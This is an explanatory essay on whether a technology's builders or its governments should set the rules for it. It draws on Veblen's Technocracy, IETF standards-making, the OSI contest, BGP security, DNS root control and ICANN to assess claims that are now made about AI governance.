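# Should Engineers or Governments Steer New Technology? The Historical Record and AI

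## What did technologists claim, and how can the claim be tested?

Engineer-led governance means that the scientists, engineers or firms that build a technology set the main rules for its development and use. People have advocated it since the early twentieth century, first for industrial machinery and later for nuclear reactors, genetic engineering and the internet. Some now advocate it for artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that develop the most capable models already write many of the rules for testing and releasing them.

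The case rests on a comparison with governments, and it contains four arguments that speakers often run together:

- Builders know more about the technology than anyone else does.
- They act faster than legislatures and agencies.
- They are less partisan than politicians.
- Governments that get hold of a technology early will overreact to it or suppress it.

Any one of these can be true while another is false. For example, a chemist may understand a new pesticide better than any official but have a stake in selling it, and clumsy government regulation may still do less damage than an unaccountable firm.

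### Veblen and the Technocrats

The American economist Thorstein Veblen put the arguments from knowledge and neutrality about as strongly as anyone has. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he described modern industry as a single system of interlocking mechanical processes, in which trouble in any part upsets the rest. He argued that running this system required technical training, so the engineers "alone are competent to manage it". In his view, statesmen got in their way by diverting resources to benefit one nation at the expense of others. Financiers did so by holding output below capacity to keep prices profitable, and they had fallen so far behind the technology that they could no longer judge it. Production engineers, he wrote, had "no commercial bias".

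Veblen conceded that if engineers did take control, "the best they can do may not be good enough". In his last chapter he sketched a "Soviet of technicians" (a soviet is a council), a small executive body of engineers and others who understood resources, transport and distribution. He wanted it to employ economists, because engineers knew little about how an economy works, and to exclude anyone with experience in big business. He thought the scheme was a remote prospect, because engineers were scattered employees whom owners could fire, and the public saw them as over-specialised cranks who needed a businessman's supervision. Without at least the public's tolerance, he thought, a strike by technicians would produce only some hardship.

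Eleven years later, during the Great Depression, the Technocracy movement took up a similar idea. Its leader, Howard Scott, had known Veblen in New York and had run a small research group, the Technical Alliance, to which Veblen belonged. The link between their ideas is weaker than this suggests, since Scott (1965) recalled in *History and Purpose of Technocracy* that he had objected to the "Soviet of Technicians" at the time. In December 1932, *Time* described a plan to have all 300,000 American engineers and technical experts run the country. The Technocrats were surveying the energy use of North American industry from offices at Columbia University. They proposed to replace dollars with energy tokens, and they promised everyone a large and equal income for perhaps 12½ hours of work a week over 20 years. Scott never explained how the country would move to the new system.

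Scott had also misled people about himself. Colleagues in the Technical Alliance had believed that he held a doctorate from a German technical college. Time magazine reported that he had worked in a cement-pouring gang and later delivered floor polish, and that none of the editors and tycoons he had impressed could say where he had trained.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Technocracy Movement*, the movement essentially ended in 1933, though it probably helped prepare opinion for a larger federal role in the economy. That January, Scott gave a rambling radio address, the press turned on him, the Columbia group split, and the influential American Engineering Council condemned the movement. A hostile 1933 article, the World Socialist Movement's *Technocracy*, quotes a joke by Al Smith, the former governor of New York, about the defeated president Herbert Hoover, a mining engineer: "we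 have just finished an era of government by engineers in Washington". Scott's own organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, carried on for decades, with grey uniforms and a salute for its "Chief Engineer". Some historians credit Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal with taking away the movement's audience. William Akin, who wrote a history of the movement, blamed its lack of any workable theory of how to bring about political change.

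This evidence doesn't show whether engineers would have governed well, because they never got the chance. But the Scott affair shows a difficulty in the argument from knowledge. If only experts can judge the work, outsiders have trouble telling an expert from an impostor. Bankers, editors and professors all failed to do so for months in Scott's case.

### Later versions of the four arguments

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, applied the argument from knowledge to AI in 2023. According to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023), he believed that nobody outside the industry could know enough to define "reasonable boundaries" for the technology. By December 2024 he was calling for a government role. After citing the late Henry Kissinger's similar view, he told an interviewer, "The technologists should not be the only ones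 making these decisions" (Fortune, 2024). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because technical knowledge can establish what a machine can do but mostly can't settle what people should have to put up with from it.

Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal nuclear research centre, gave the fullest statement of the argument from speed. In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) reasoned that a social problem exists because many people behave badly, so solving it means persuading all of them. He argued that a technological problem needs far fewer decisions. President Kennedy had decided almost alone to send a man to the moon, and that was enough to start the programme. Weinberg therefore looked for "technological fixes" that would spare society the persuading. One was the intrauterine device, which a woman has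 to accept only once, whereas she has to remember a contraceptive pill every day. He reported that India was distributing five million devices a year in the hope of cutting annual births from 20 million to 13 million.

Weinberg granted that technological fixes tend to replace one social problem with another. He thought that technology could "buy time" for social reform but never replace it. His model projects, the atomic bomb and the moon landing, also fit poorly with the idea that governments are too slow, because both were federal projects in which a president chose the goal and taxpayers paid for the work.

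In a press column that the blog Never Yet Melted (2011) reposted, Schmidt recalled a 1995 dinner at which Andy Grove, a founder of the chip maker Intel, said that high technology runs three times faster than normal business and government three times slower, which leaves a "nine-times gap". Grove meant this more as a joke than as a measurement. Even if the ratio were right, a fast decision is an advantage only if it is good or easy to undo.

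After Veblen, the engineers of the internet also claimed to be neutral. One of them, David Clark, said in 1992 that they rejected "kings, presidents and voting". Money is the obvious threat to neutrality, but people who have built a tool also tend to notice the problems it fits, even when they have nothing to sell. Weinberg, who headed a nuclear laboratory, doubted that Americans would have worried nearly so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not offered a neat solution. In the same lecture he recommended reactors for desalting seawater, making fertiliser and cleaning the air, and he may have been right about all three.

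John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, expressed the fear of government most forcefully. The United States had just passed a telecommunications law that, by Barlow's account, made swearing online punishable by a $250,000 fine. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told governments that they did not know the internet's users or their world, and had no sovereignty there. Where there were real wrongs, he wrote, "we will identify them and address them by our means". He had a point about the law, which covered a great deal of ordinary speech. Yet the Supreme Court struck down its main indecency provisions in 1997, so one branch of government corrected the overreach of the others. In the 2011 column, Schmidt worried more about innovation than liberty. He argued that regulation sets a path that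 favours whatever already exists.

### Engineers, scientists and executives

"Technologists" covers people with different incentives. Engineers in a firm want their product to work and may well be the first to know when it doesn't, but they can lose their jobs for insisting that it doesn't. Research scientists compete for discoveries, reputation and grants. Many of them have no product to sell, which gave some weight to the biochemist Paul Berg's claim that scientists could govern themselves, but a rule that stops an experiment also works against their interests. Executives have duties to investors. In remarks published by MIT Sloan, Schmidt, a former executive, asked how anybody would get agreement from chief executives who are "independent of what they say, driven by revenue".

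Veblen's argument applied only to engineers. He wanted them free of their employers, and he thought a businessman's training made a person unfit to direct industry in the public interest. His reasoning therefore counts against letting a company set its own rules when the head of the company justifies this by citing engineers' reputation for impartiality.

### The basic terms

Self-regulation means that an industry or profession writes rules for its own members and enforces them. British advertisers, for example, write and pay for a code covering print, poster and online advertisements. They also set up an independent body, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), to investigate complaints and order changes, as the ASA explains.

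A government backstop is a public authority that can step in with law, money or licences if self-regulation fails. If an advertiser keeps breaking the code, the ASA can refer the case to Trading Standards, the consumer-protection service that the ASA calls its "legal backstop".

In co-regulation, a private body sets rules or carries out inspections day to day under the supervision of a public authority. Since November 2004 the ASA has handled television and radio advertisements under contract from Ofcom, the state communications regulator. Ofcom must approve major changes to the broadcasting code and, according to a UK government case study, kept its statutory functions. The ASA says it very rarely needs to refer anyone to either authority. That could mean the threat of referral works, or that the ASA seldom presses advertisers hard enough to need it.

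Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* concerned allegations that American inspectors at a Louisiana office had taken gifts, reportedly including hunting and fishing trips, from the oil and gas companies they dealt with. The Department of the Interior's press release *Salazar* (2010) confirmed that staff at that office had accepted sports tickets and lunches at times between 2000 and 2008. Such gifts are one way capture begins, though they do not prove that anyone passed an unsafe platform.

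Competence is the ability to foresee harms, choose measures that work and correct errors. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind other people. An engineer who can calculate what load a bridge will bear and spot the first cracks has competence. An elected council has the legitimacy to decide whether to build the bridge and whose houses to demolish for it, even if no councillor could do the calculation.

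Claims to superior knowledge and speed are claims about competence. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing better ever gives someone a right to decide, so a technologist who is right on both points may still have no authority over anyone. Barlow addressed legitimacy directly, arguing that governments need the consent of the governed and that internet users had not given it. But he also wrote, "We have no elected government, nor are we likely to have one." People who were affected by the internet but did not use it had not consented to his arrangements either.

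### Five tests

Historical cases can bear on the claim only if each one faces the same questions.

1. Who held authority in fact? Job titles are a poor guide. Authority lies with whoever could stop the work, cut off the money or withdraw permission. On Weinberg's telling, the scientists built the atomic bomb but President Roosevelt decided to pursue it.
2. What did the people in charge foresee? The best evidence is a document from before the harm, since memories improve afterwards. A danger that builders identified and dismissed counts against them more heavily than one that nobody imagined.
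3. What outcomes followed? These include benefits as well as injuries, and also the useful things that caution delayed or prevented.
4. Who corrected the errors? It may have been the builders, or it may have been courts, journalists, rival firms or legislators. If outsiders made most of the corrections, the case supports a government backstop more than it supports self-regulation.
5. Who had no say? In Weinberg's account of birth control, Indian women appear as people to persuade, perhaps with a flat fee, and never as people to consult. A fix can succeed on its own terms and still fail this test.

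The first question comes before the others because the answer affects how much a technology's results can show. If a government agency was paying for the technology and licensing it all along, the results, good or bad, are weak evidence about whether to leave engineers alone.

### What a handful of cases can show

People most often cite the early internet, civilian nuclear power and recombinant DNA. Chemicals, aviation, cryptography and embryo research bring the total to only seven cases. If engineers had governed all seven and five had turned out well, the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 29% to 96%, which is compatible with engineers usually failing and with their almost always succeeding. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because it treats the cases as a random and independent sample, although the same people, agencies and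 ideas appear in several of them.

These cases are also not a random sample. A technology tends to enter the debate because it caused a memorable disaster or because a feared disaster never happened. Technologies whose builders governed them quietly, with middling results, get little attention. Advocates then choose among the remaining cases, where they can easily find support for either side.

The hardest problem is that nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. If scientists restrained themselves and no accident followed, the restraint may have prevented one, or the danger may never have existed. It helps a little to compare two countries that governed the same technology differently, or one country before and after it changed its system, as Britain did when Ofcom handed regulation of broadcast advertising to the ASA. But other things change at the same time (in that case, much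 advertising moved online), and countries that choose different rules usually differ in other ways.

A few cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims than for measuring success rates. Schmidt's 2023 statement allowed no exceptions, so a single outsider who understood a technology well enough to set a sound limit on it would disprove the statement. The milder claim that builders usually do better than governments is much harder to refute, and seven cases cannot establish it either.

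## Did the internet's engineers set standards better than governments did?

People cite the internet more often than any other case in favour of engineer-led governance. In *Why the Internet is Good*, Reagle (1998), then on leave from a web standards body, argued that the internet's own institutions had resolved most of its technical and social problems well, so governments should "tread lightly upon the Net" and might even learn from it. The record mostly supports him on technical standards. But American taxpayers paid for the early internet, federal contractors ran its central parts, and its engineers put off security problems that still cause trouble.

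### How the IETF makes a standard

Since 1986, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has written protocols, which are rules that let machines from different makers exchange data. It has no formal members, and anyone with an email address can join the debates on its mailing lists.

An engineer proposes a standard by posting a draft, which lapses after six months unless someone updates it. If there is enough interest, a working group takes over the draft and revises it on its mailing list and at meetings. When the chair judges that the group has reached "rough consensus", the draft goes to a steering group of senior engineers. They ask the whole IETF for final comments, in a "last call", and then approve the draft or send it back.

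*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how a chair should judge consensus. If the chair asks whether everyone likes a proposal, people who merely prefer something else will object. The chair should instead ask whether anyone cannot live with it, and why. The group then has to consider each objection. It may change the design, or it may decide that the flaw is real but not worth fixing, in which case the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees.

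The number of people on each side doesn't decide the matter by itself. Five people who have found a technical fault can hold up a hundred who have no answer to it, and five can prevail over a hundred who keep repeating an objection the group has already answered. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum to gauge opinion in the room.

The IETF could hardly hold votes, because it has no members and nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Rough consensus also makes it harder for a company to win by filling the room with its employees. But it depends heavily on the chair's fairness and technical judgement, although objectors can appeal. Resnick complained that the IETF was increasingly letting majorities win without considering the minority's concerns.

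The process isn't especially fast, even for a document that only gives advice and changes no rules. Resnick (2013) had circulated a draft of one such document by March 2013. The IETF's *Last Call* (2013) gave people until 4 November to comment, the steering group announced its approval in the IETF's *Document Action* (2014) in April 2014, and the document was published that June.

IETF engineers also believe in "running code", meaning a working program should count for more than an elegant design on paper. But the formal rules let a specification become a Proposed Standard, the first level, before anyone has implemented it. To become a full Internet Standard, it needs wide use and at least two independent implementations that work together. Many protocols in daily use have stayed at the first level because companies adopt them anyway.

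### The contest with OSI

In the 1980s most Western governments backed a rival to the internet's standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces both efforts back to one international group of researchers who wanted to link computer networks. In 1975 the group submitted a design to the international committee for telephone and telegraph standards. The telephone engineers who dominated the committee rejected it as too risky and untested.

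The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, then gave up on international committees and joined ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. There he and Robert Kahn directed the development of TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries small packets of data across networks, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) checks that they all arrive and puts them in order. Many of Cerf's former colleagues turned to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a nongovernmental body, which formed a committee on OSI in 1977 at the suggestion of the British computer industry. They hoped to open up a market that IBM and the state telephone monopolies intended to dominate.

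By the mid-1980s OSI looked certain to win. The European Economic Community, IBM, and governments in Europe, North America and Asia had invested in it. The American government was paying for TCP/IP, but it also came to back OSI. In 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move gradually to OSI, and in 1988 the Department of Commerce ordered that all computers bought by federal agencies after August 1990 use it. Some of the internet's own engineers expected TCP/IP to lose. The IETF's *Towards the Future Internet Architecture*, from 1991, records the view that they should let TCP/IP "strangle in its success" and switch to OSI.

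OSI stalled because its committees could not agree. Anyone with an interest could take part, including companies with reasons to delay. John Day, a member of the American delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives played the other delegates "like a violin". Computer engineers wanted each packet to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a path first, as for a phone call. The committee put both options into the standard, which made it bigger and more complicated.

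TCP/IP, meanwhile, already worked. It was also free, while companies that wanted to use OSI had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection.

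Officials backed the losing standard, OSI, with a purchasing rule before the market had shown which standard worked better. Their choice was less foolish than it looks now, because the internet's managers barred commercial traffic from its publicly funded backbone until 1992, and businesses that wanted to connect different makes of computer had few alternatives to OSI. Engineers designed both systems with government support, so it is misleading to call this a contest between engineers and governments. OSI's more open committee lost to a small group with a generous sponsor. Russell called a later chapter on the subject *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014).

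### The revolt of 1992

IP gave each address 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and as the internet grew, engineers could see that these would run out. In June 1992 the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee of senior figures above the IETF, met in Kobe, Japan, and proposed building the next version of IP on CLNP, an OSI protocol with much longer addresses.

Many participants were furious that the board had decided in private and bypassed the IETF working groups, which were already developing alternatives. They also objected that ISO might gain control over later changes to the internet's central protocol. Some suspected that computer makers that had invested in OSI had too much influence.

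In July 1992, David Clark of MIT, a former chairman of the board, spoke at an IETF meeting of nearly 700 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Clark, 1992), the slides for his talk, contains the lines that became the IETF's motto: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Less famously, it also lists what the community was bad at, which was adapting its processes to its size and setting long-term direction.

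The board withdrew its plan at that meeting. Afterwards the IETF limited its leaders' terms and set up a nominating committee drawn at random from volunteers.

Participants still disagree about who was at fault. Dave Crocker wrote in *OSI* (2013), a thread on an internet history mailing list, that the board had cut short a healthy debate in which CLNP was doing well on technical merit. His view carries some weight because he had worked on a competing proposal. Tony Li replied in the same thread that the board had misstepped but that "the community overreacted" (*OSI*, 2013).

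It is hard to show that the revolt produced a better protocol. Tim Dixon, who worked for the association of European research networks, compared the remaining candidates in 1993 and found them too similar to choose between on technical grounds. The IETF defined its own successor protocol, IP version 6, in 1996. By Russell's account, it carried about 1% of internet traffic in 2013, though its share has grown a great deal since. CLNP might have spread just as slowly, because any new protocol would have had to replace equipment that already worked.

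The revolt is easier to defend on grounds of legitimacy. The people who would have to build and run the new protocol had no say in the board's decision, and they overturned it within weeks. Few governments correct themselves that quickly. But only people already in the IETF, most of them American, took part, and they were choosing for everyone who would later depend on the internet.

The new arrangements did not keep the IETF fast either. *The Great Debate*, another thread on the history list, reproduces a February 1995 complaint by Fred Baker, a working group chair. Companies were telling him that the wait for a standard exceeded their "threshold of pain", so they felt forced to use proprietary methods instead.

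### Public money and central control

*The myth of the decentralised internet* (Mathew, 2016) examined how data is routed across the internet and found central control at every stage. The popular view is still that the internet flourished because governments left it alone.

The ARPANET, the internet's first ancestor, began in 1969 with money from ARPA, a federal agency. The machines that passed data between its sites could route it automatically, but a single firm, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, monitored and managed them all under contract to ARPA. The ARPANET's successor, the NSFNET, began in 1985 with money from another federal agency, the National Science Foundation. Universities and other institutions connected to regional networks, which connected to one national backbone.

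The backbone's operators kept a database of which network could carry traffic to which addresses. A new network could connect only once its details were in the database, and routers (the machines that forward packets) blocked any network's claim to carry traffic to addresses not listed for it.

This does not mean that officials designed the protocols. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, an April 2026 post on the history list, acknowledges that the funders sometimes asserted themselves at important moments, but describes the daily work as winning agreement among "highly independent participants". The sponsors seem to have set the broad goal, provided the money and left most technical decisions to people who understood them. That is a good argument for delegating to engineers, but the internet's early growth is little evidence of how they would do without a public sponsor.

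### Security and the trust built into BGP

The early protocols did little to establish who was communicating. A sender could put a false return address on an IP packet, and nothing in the packet showed which person was at the keyboard. The danger was foreseeable. In the same 1992 talk, Clark warned that "large networks and poor security don't mix" and called security "the problem we love to ignore". He summed up the plan at the time as "Leave security at end point. Pray." The end points were the computers attached to the network, which other people made and maintained. Bradner (2006), in *Internet architecture*, judged that the talk had aged "rather well".

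The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which connects the internet's separate networks, is an example of the harm the omission caused. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass the announcement on, each adding its own number to the route, until routers around the world have a route to those addresses. When two announcements overlap, routers use the one for the smaller block because it is more specific. The first version of BGP came out in 1989 and had no way to check whether an announcement was true.

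This mattered little at the time. The engineers who ran the NSFNET mostly knew one another ("everybody trusted everybody", several of them told Mathew), and the backbone's filters caught mistakes. In 1995 commercial providers replaced the NSFNET, and its filters were lost. The planners had foreseen the danger, and the National Science Foundation had paid for a new public database of routes. But nobody had to use it, and many providers withheld their details because competitors could have used the information to identify those providers' customers.

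On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube on the government's orders. It announced that it could reach 256 of YouTube's addresses, intending to discard the traffic, and its supplier in Hong Kong passed the announcement on to other countries. YouTube had announced the same addresses as part of a block of 1,024. Routers use the route for the smaller block, so much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. The government's order started the failure, but it spread worldwide because BGP, the internet's routing protocol, gave other networks no way to tell that the announcement was false.

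Since then the IETF has developed a partial remedy, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). It uses cryptographic signatures to confirm which network may announce which addresses, and the regional registries that allocate addresses vouch for the signatures. Mathew found that some engineers distrusted it because it gave a central authority some control over their routing. By 2024, 35 years after the first version of BGP, signatures covered about half of all routes. The signatures confirm only where a route begins, so a network can still announce a false path for the rest of the route.

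In the engineers' defence, stricter checks in the 1980s might have made the internet slower to build and harder to join, and OSI's committees did little to show that a more complete design would have reached users. But Clark's slides show that leading engineers understood the danger before the public came online and could not make anyone act on it.

### Who takes part, and whose rights count

In principle anyone can join the IETF, but *Changing Minds and Machines* (Cath-Speth, 2021) found that it is much easier for some people than for others. Corinne Cath-Speth, an anthropologist, followed the organisation from 2017 to 2020 and conducted 65 interviews. She described a confrontational style of argument that suited Western men with technical backgrounds, and alliances formed over drinks. Women often found both off-putting. Participants from poorer countries also faced high travel costs, visa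 applications that took weeks, and debates in fast English.

Engineers at the IETF officially speak for themselves, not their employers, but an argument from someone at Google or Cisco carried extra weight. One interviewee saw little point in working on a standard that "the big players" did not want to use. The reason is partly practical, since a standard that the largest companies ignore may accomplish nothing, but it means that technical merit alone does not decide disputes.

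Cath-Speth also followed a group of campaigners who wanted engineers to consider how each protocol might affect human rights such as privacy and free expression. In 2017 the campaigners published guidelines through the IETF's research arm. Cath reported in *The Technology We Choose to Create* that, three years later, very few standards documents had a section on human rights, and one of those sections celebrated the right to bear arms.

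Many engineers objected that the IETF is "not the protocol police". They argued that it publishes standards people may use or ignore, and that it should not tell them how to run their networks. Some feared that a human rights review would introduce the kind of central authority they had always tried to avoid.

The IETF cannot force anyone to comply with its standards. But after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, its engineers worked harder to encrypt internet traffic, including the lookups that show which websites a person visits. When Cath-Speth asked about companies that collect the same information, a senior engineer told her that their business model was "out of scope". The IETF evidently protects some rights through its designs, and its participants choose which ones.

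Cath-Speth had co-written the campaigners' guidelines, so she was not a detached observer. She also found many interviewees through her own contacts and their recommendations, so her work is better evidence of how the IETF excludes people than of how many participants hold a given view. Other scholars blamed the campaigners, arguing that they exaggerated how much a protocol can determine what happens in society.

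### The IETF's authority in 2025 and 2026

The IETF still maintains many of the protocols the internet runs on, though a separate body, ICANN, coordinates the system of domain names. The IETF's influence depends on companies finding it useful to agree with one another, and the largest companies can now do that without it. A participant since the early 1990s told Cath-Speth that a big company can settle a matter with three others, and something like 89% of the internet then runs on the result. The figure was a guess. The April 2026 post on the history list asks whether the old model of participation and decision-making still fully applies.

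Both standards bodies and individual companies have worked on standards for AI. In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group to develop a standard way for website owners to say whether AI companies may use their material, but the IETF has no power to make those companies respect the owners' wishes. A single company, Anthropic, developed the Model Context Protocol, a widely used method of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. It released the protocol in 2024 and handed it to an industry foundation in December 2025.

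## Could engineers run the internet's name system and police abuse?

People can ignore the IETF's standards, but they have less choice about domain names, because only one organisation can run .com at a time and somebody has to decide which. Jon Postel, an engineer, did much of the work of assigning names and numbers from the 1970s until 1998. This worked smoothly until domain names became worth money.

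### The root and the power to edit it

A name such as example.org stands for a numerical address that machines use. To find the address, a user's computer queries a server that usually belongs to the internet provider. That server works through the name from right to left. A root server directs it to the machines that keep the list of .org names, one of those machines directs it to the server for example.org, and that server supplies the address. Providers store the answers for a while, so most lookups skip the early steps.

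The root zone is the file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org, .com or .uk, and the servers responsible for each. Thirteen root servers publish identical copies. Whoever edits the master copy can add a top-level domain, give it to a different operator or delete it, and almost nobody can reach the sites under a deleted domain. Domain Incite's *Who runs the internet?* explains that the editor could, in theory, assign .uk to servers in Canada.

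This power depends on the cooperation of root server operators, who choose where to get the file, and internet providers, who choose which root servers to use. Starting in 1996, several groups set up rival roots, but only a fraction of users could see their domains, according to NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. A rival root is of little use unless nearly everyone switches to it at once, because otherwise the same name could lead to two different places.

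### Postel's list

Postel began keeping the list of names and addresses as a graduate student in Los Angeles and continued the work at the University of Southern California. ARPA paid for it under a series of contracts. His duties became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), though in practice IANA was Postel and a few colleagues. John Klensin, another internet engineer, recalled in the Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012) that Postel took advice in private but insisted on making final decisions himself, so that he would take the blame if they went wrong.

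From the end of 1992 a private company, Network Solutions, registered names under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. It also ran server A, from which the other 12 root servers copied the file. Taxpayers covered the cost until about 90% of registrations were coming from companies, a figure Postel gave the Los Angeles Times in *Net's Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*. Network Solutions then began to charge fees, and people objected that it had a monopoly.

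In May 1996 Postel proposed up to 50 competing registries, each with up to three new top-level domains. Other engineers criticised the plan, and revised drafts failed to win agreement. IANA and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the IETF, then set up a committee, which proposed seven new domains and a shared registry through which many companies could sell names. Eighty-eight companies signed up, but businesses complained that engineers had dominated the committee, and trademark owners disliked the burdens the plan would place on them. The engineers had nearly finished a working system, but they had no accepted authority to decide who would profit from new names.

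### The redirect of January 1998

On 28 January 1998, two days before the Commerce Department released its own plan, Postel asked operators of the other root servers to copy the file from his machine instead of server A. The Internet Hall of Fame says eight of the 12 organisations complied, while Tech Monitor reported five. The file stayed the same, so lookups gave the same results as before.

Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, reproduced Postel's emails. In the first, Postel called the change a "small step" towards the day when IANA would edit and publish the root itself, and he didn't mention a test. He called it a test in a statement to the press, and again on 3 February, when he told the operators to switch back.

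Becky Burr of the Commerce Department complained to the Associated Press that Postel had acted "without consultation with the United States government". *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) preserves her remarks. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, said publicly that Postel had been within his rights. But Simon had a taped interview in which Magaziner said that Postel had suggested the word "test" during a telephone call, to save face.

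Engineers still disagreed about Postel's motive years later. Dave Crocker wrote that Network Solutions might have "gone rogue", meaning changed the master file on its own authority, and that Postel needed a way round the company. Simon replied that nobody had produced documents showing an urgent threat, and he regarded the act as basically political. Postel told the Los Angeles Times that IANA had to be ready to run the master server once Network Solutions became one competitor among many. He explained not asking officials by saying, "IANA never asked them before about anything."

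It is clearer that the government had the final say. Postel's reputation was enough to redirect a large share of the root servers, but he reversed the change within a week, after what Simon described as strong threats from the government. The French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer concluded that the affair had proved the American government stronger than the "mythical" internet community. Postel could run the list for decades without asking anyone because his sponsors rarely cared about the outcome, but he had no independent right to overrule them when they did.

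### ICANN and the Commerce Department's veto

NTIA published its final policy in June 1998, after receiving more than 650 comments on the draft. It wanted a private, non-profit corporation to manage names and addresses, with a board that reflected the internet's users around the world. It argued that because names now had commercial value, people who were not formally accountable to internet users should no longer decide case by case which top-level domains to add. This objection concerned Postel's legitimacy and would have applied even if all his technical decisions had been right.

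Postel and a lawyer, Joe Sims, drafted the rules for the new body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), and chose its first directors largely in private. Postel was going to be its chief technology officer but died in October, just as ICANN was starting. In November the Commerce Department gave ICANN day-to-day responsibility but kept the final decision on changes to the root. ICANN recommended each change, the department approved it, and Network Solutions (which Verisign bought in 2000) edited the file.

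Other governments objected to one country having this power. The National Research Council's *Signposts in Cyberspace* (2005) named Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa among the critics, but noted that the United States could in effect veto any transfer. Of the 12 organisations that operated root servers, federal agencies ran three, and six others were American. That year the US government declared that it would "maintain its historic role in authorizing changes" to the root, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Domain Names*.

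### The elections of 2000

Postel had asked the Los Angeles Times who represented the 60 million or so people then using the internet. ICANN tried to answer with a vote. Its early bylaws set aside nine of 19 board seats for ordinary users, and in October 2000 it held an online election for five of those seats, one for each region of the world. Anyone aged 16 or over with email and postal addresses could register.

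About 76,000 people completed registration and 34,035 voted, or roughly one internet user in 10,000. Voters in Africa cast 130 of the ballots. Europeans elected Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. North Americans elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer who had long criticised ICANN.

ICANN never held another global election. In February 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, argued that such elections were unworkable and that ICANN needed more support from governments. He had a point, since turnout was tiny and national campaigns had inflated registration in a few countries. But the board was deciding whether to keep seats that some of its sharpest critics had just won. Auerbach had to sue ICANN that year to inspect its corporate records, and a California court ruled in his favour.

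ICANN's new bylaws in December 2002 ended the elected seats and had a nominating committee choose about half the board. The Commerce Department could have made elections a condition of its support, but it renewed its agreement with ICANN without requiring them. In 2010, groups representing individual users gained the right to choose one voting director.

### The end of American stewardship

In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand its role to the "global multistakeholder community". In multistakeholder governance, companies, technical experts, civil society and governments share decisions. NTIA ruled out any plan that would give the role to another government or an intergovernmental body.

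ICANN's participants spent two years negotiating how to hold its board to account without oversight from the US Commerce Department. Four American states sued to stop the handover, a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the government's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016.

ICANN now approves changes to the root zone file, and Verisign edits it under a contract with ICANN. Five groups, representing address registries, country domains, generic domains, individual users and governments, can reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors. ICANN is still a California corporation, so American courts and officials can intervene.

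In November 2019, the Internet Society agreed to sell the non-profit registry that ran .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The society wanted an endowment so it would no longer depend on income from domain names. Many of the roughly 10 million .org names belonged to charities and campaign groups. These groups feared higher prices, because ICANN had removed the cap on .org fees a few months earlier, and they worried that a commercial owner might give in to demands for censorship. The deal would also have left the registry with $360 million of debt.

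ICANN put off its decision several times. In April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, whose office supervises charities in the state, urged ICANN to refuse consent and warned that he might act himself. The board refused two weeks later and referred to his letter in its reasons. It had the formal authority to decide, but nobody can know whether it would have blocked the sale without him. The Internet Society, the engineers' own organisation, had badly misjudged what the people who relied on .org would accept.

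### From Barlow's declaration to the 1997 policy

ICANN controls a single file, but Barlow's 1996 declaration had predicted much broader self-government online, saying that "from ethics, enlightened self-interest, and the commonweal, our governance will emerge." He didn't propose a body to hear complaints or a way to make anyone comply.

The Clinton administration adopted a milder version of Barlow's view. On 1 July 1997, the day the president ordered the privatisation of the name system, it published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead, and its second was that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Unlike Barlow, who denied that governments had any right to intervene, Clinton's advisers thought only that companies would usually do better, and they kept the option of legislating. They backed privacy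 codes written by industry but warned that pressure for government action would grow if those codes failed.

Online privacy is a fairly good test of self-regulation because the administration said in advance what it hoped for, companies had about three years to deliver it, and a public agency checked the results.

### The privacy surveys

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, judged websites by four principles. A site should tell visitors what data it collects, give them a choice about further uses, let them see and correct their data, and keep the data reasonably secure. In 1998 and 2000, FTC staff visited samples of commercial sites, recorded what personal information each requested, and examined what it had published about privacy. Mary Culnan of Georgetown University ran a similar survey in 1999, with industry funding.

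| Survey | Sites in main sample | Collected personal information | Published anything about privacy | Met all four principles, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
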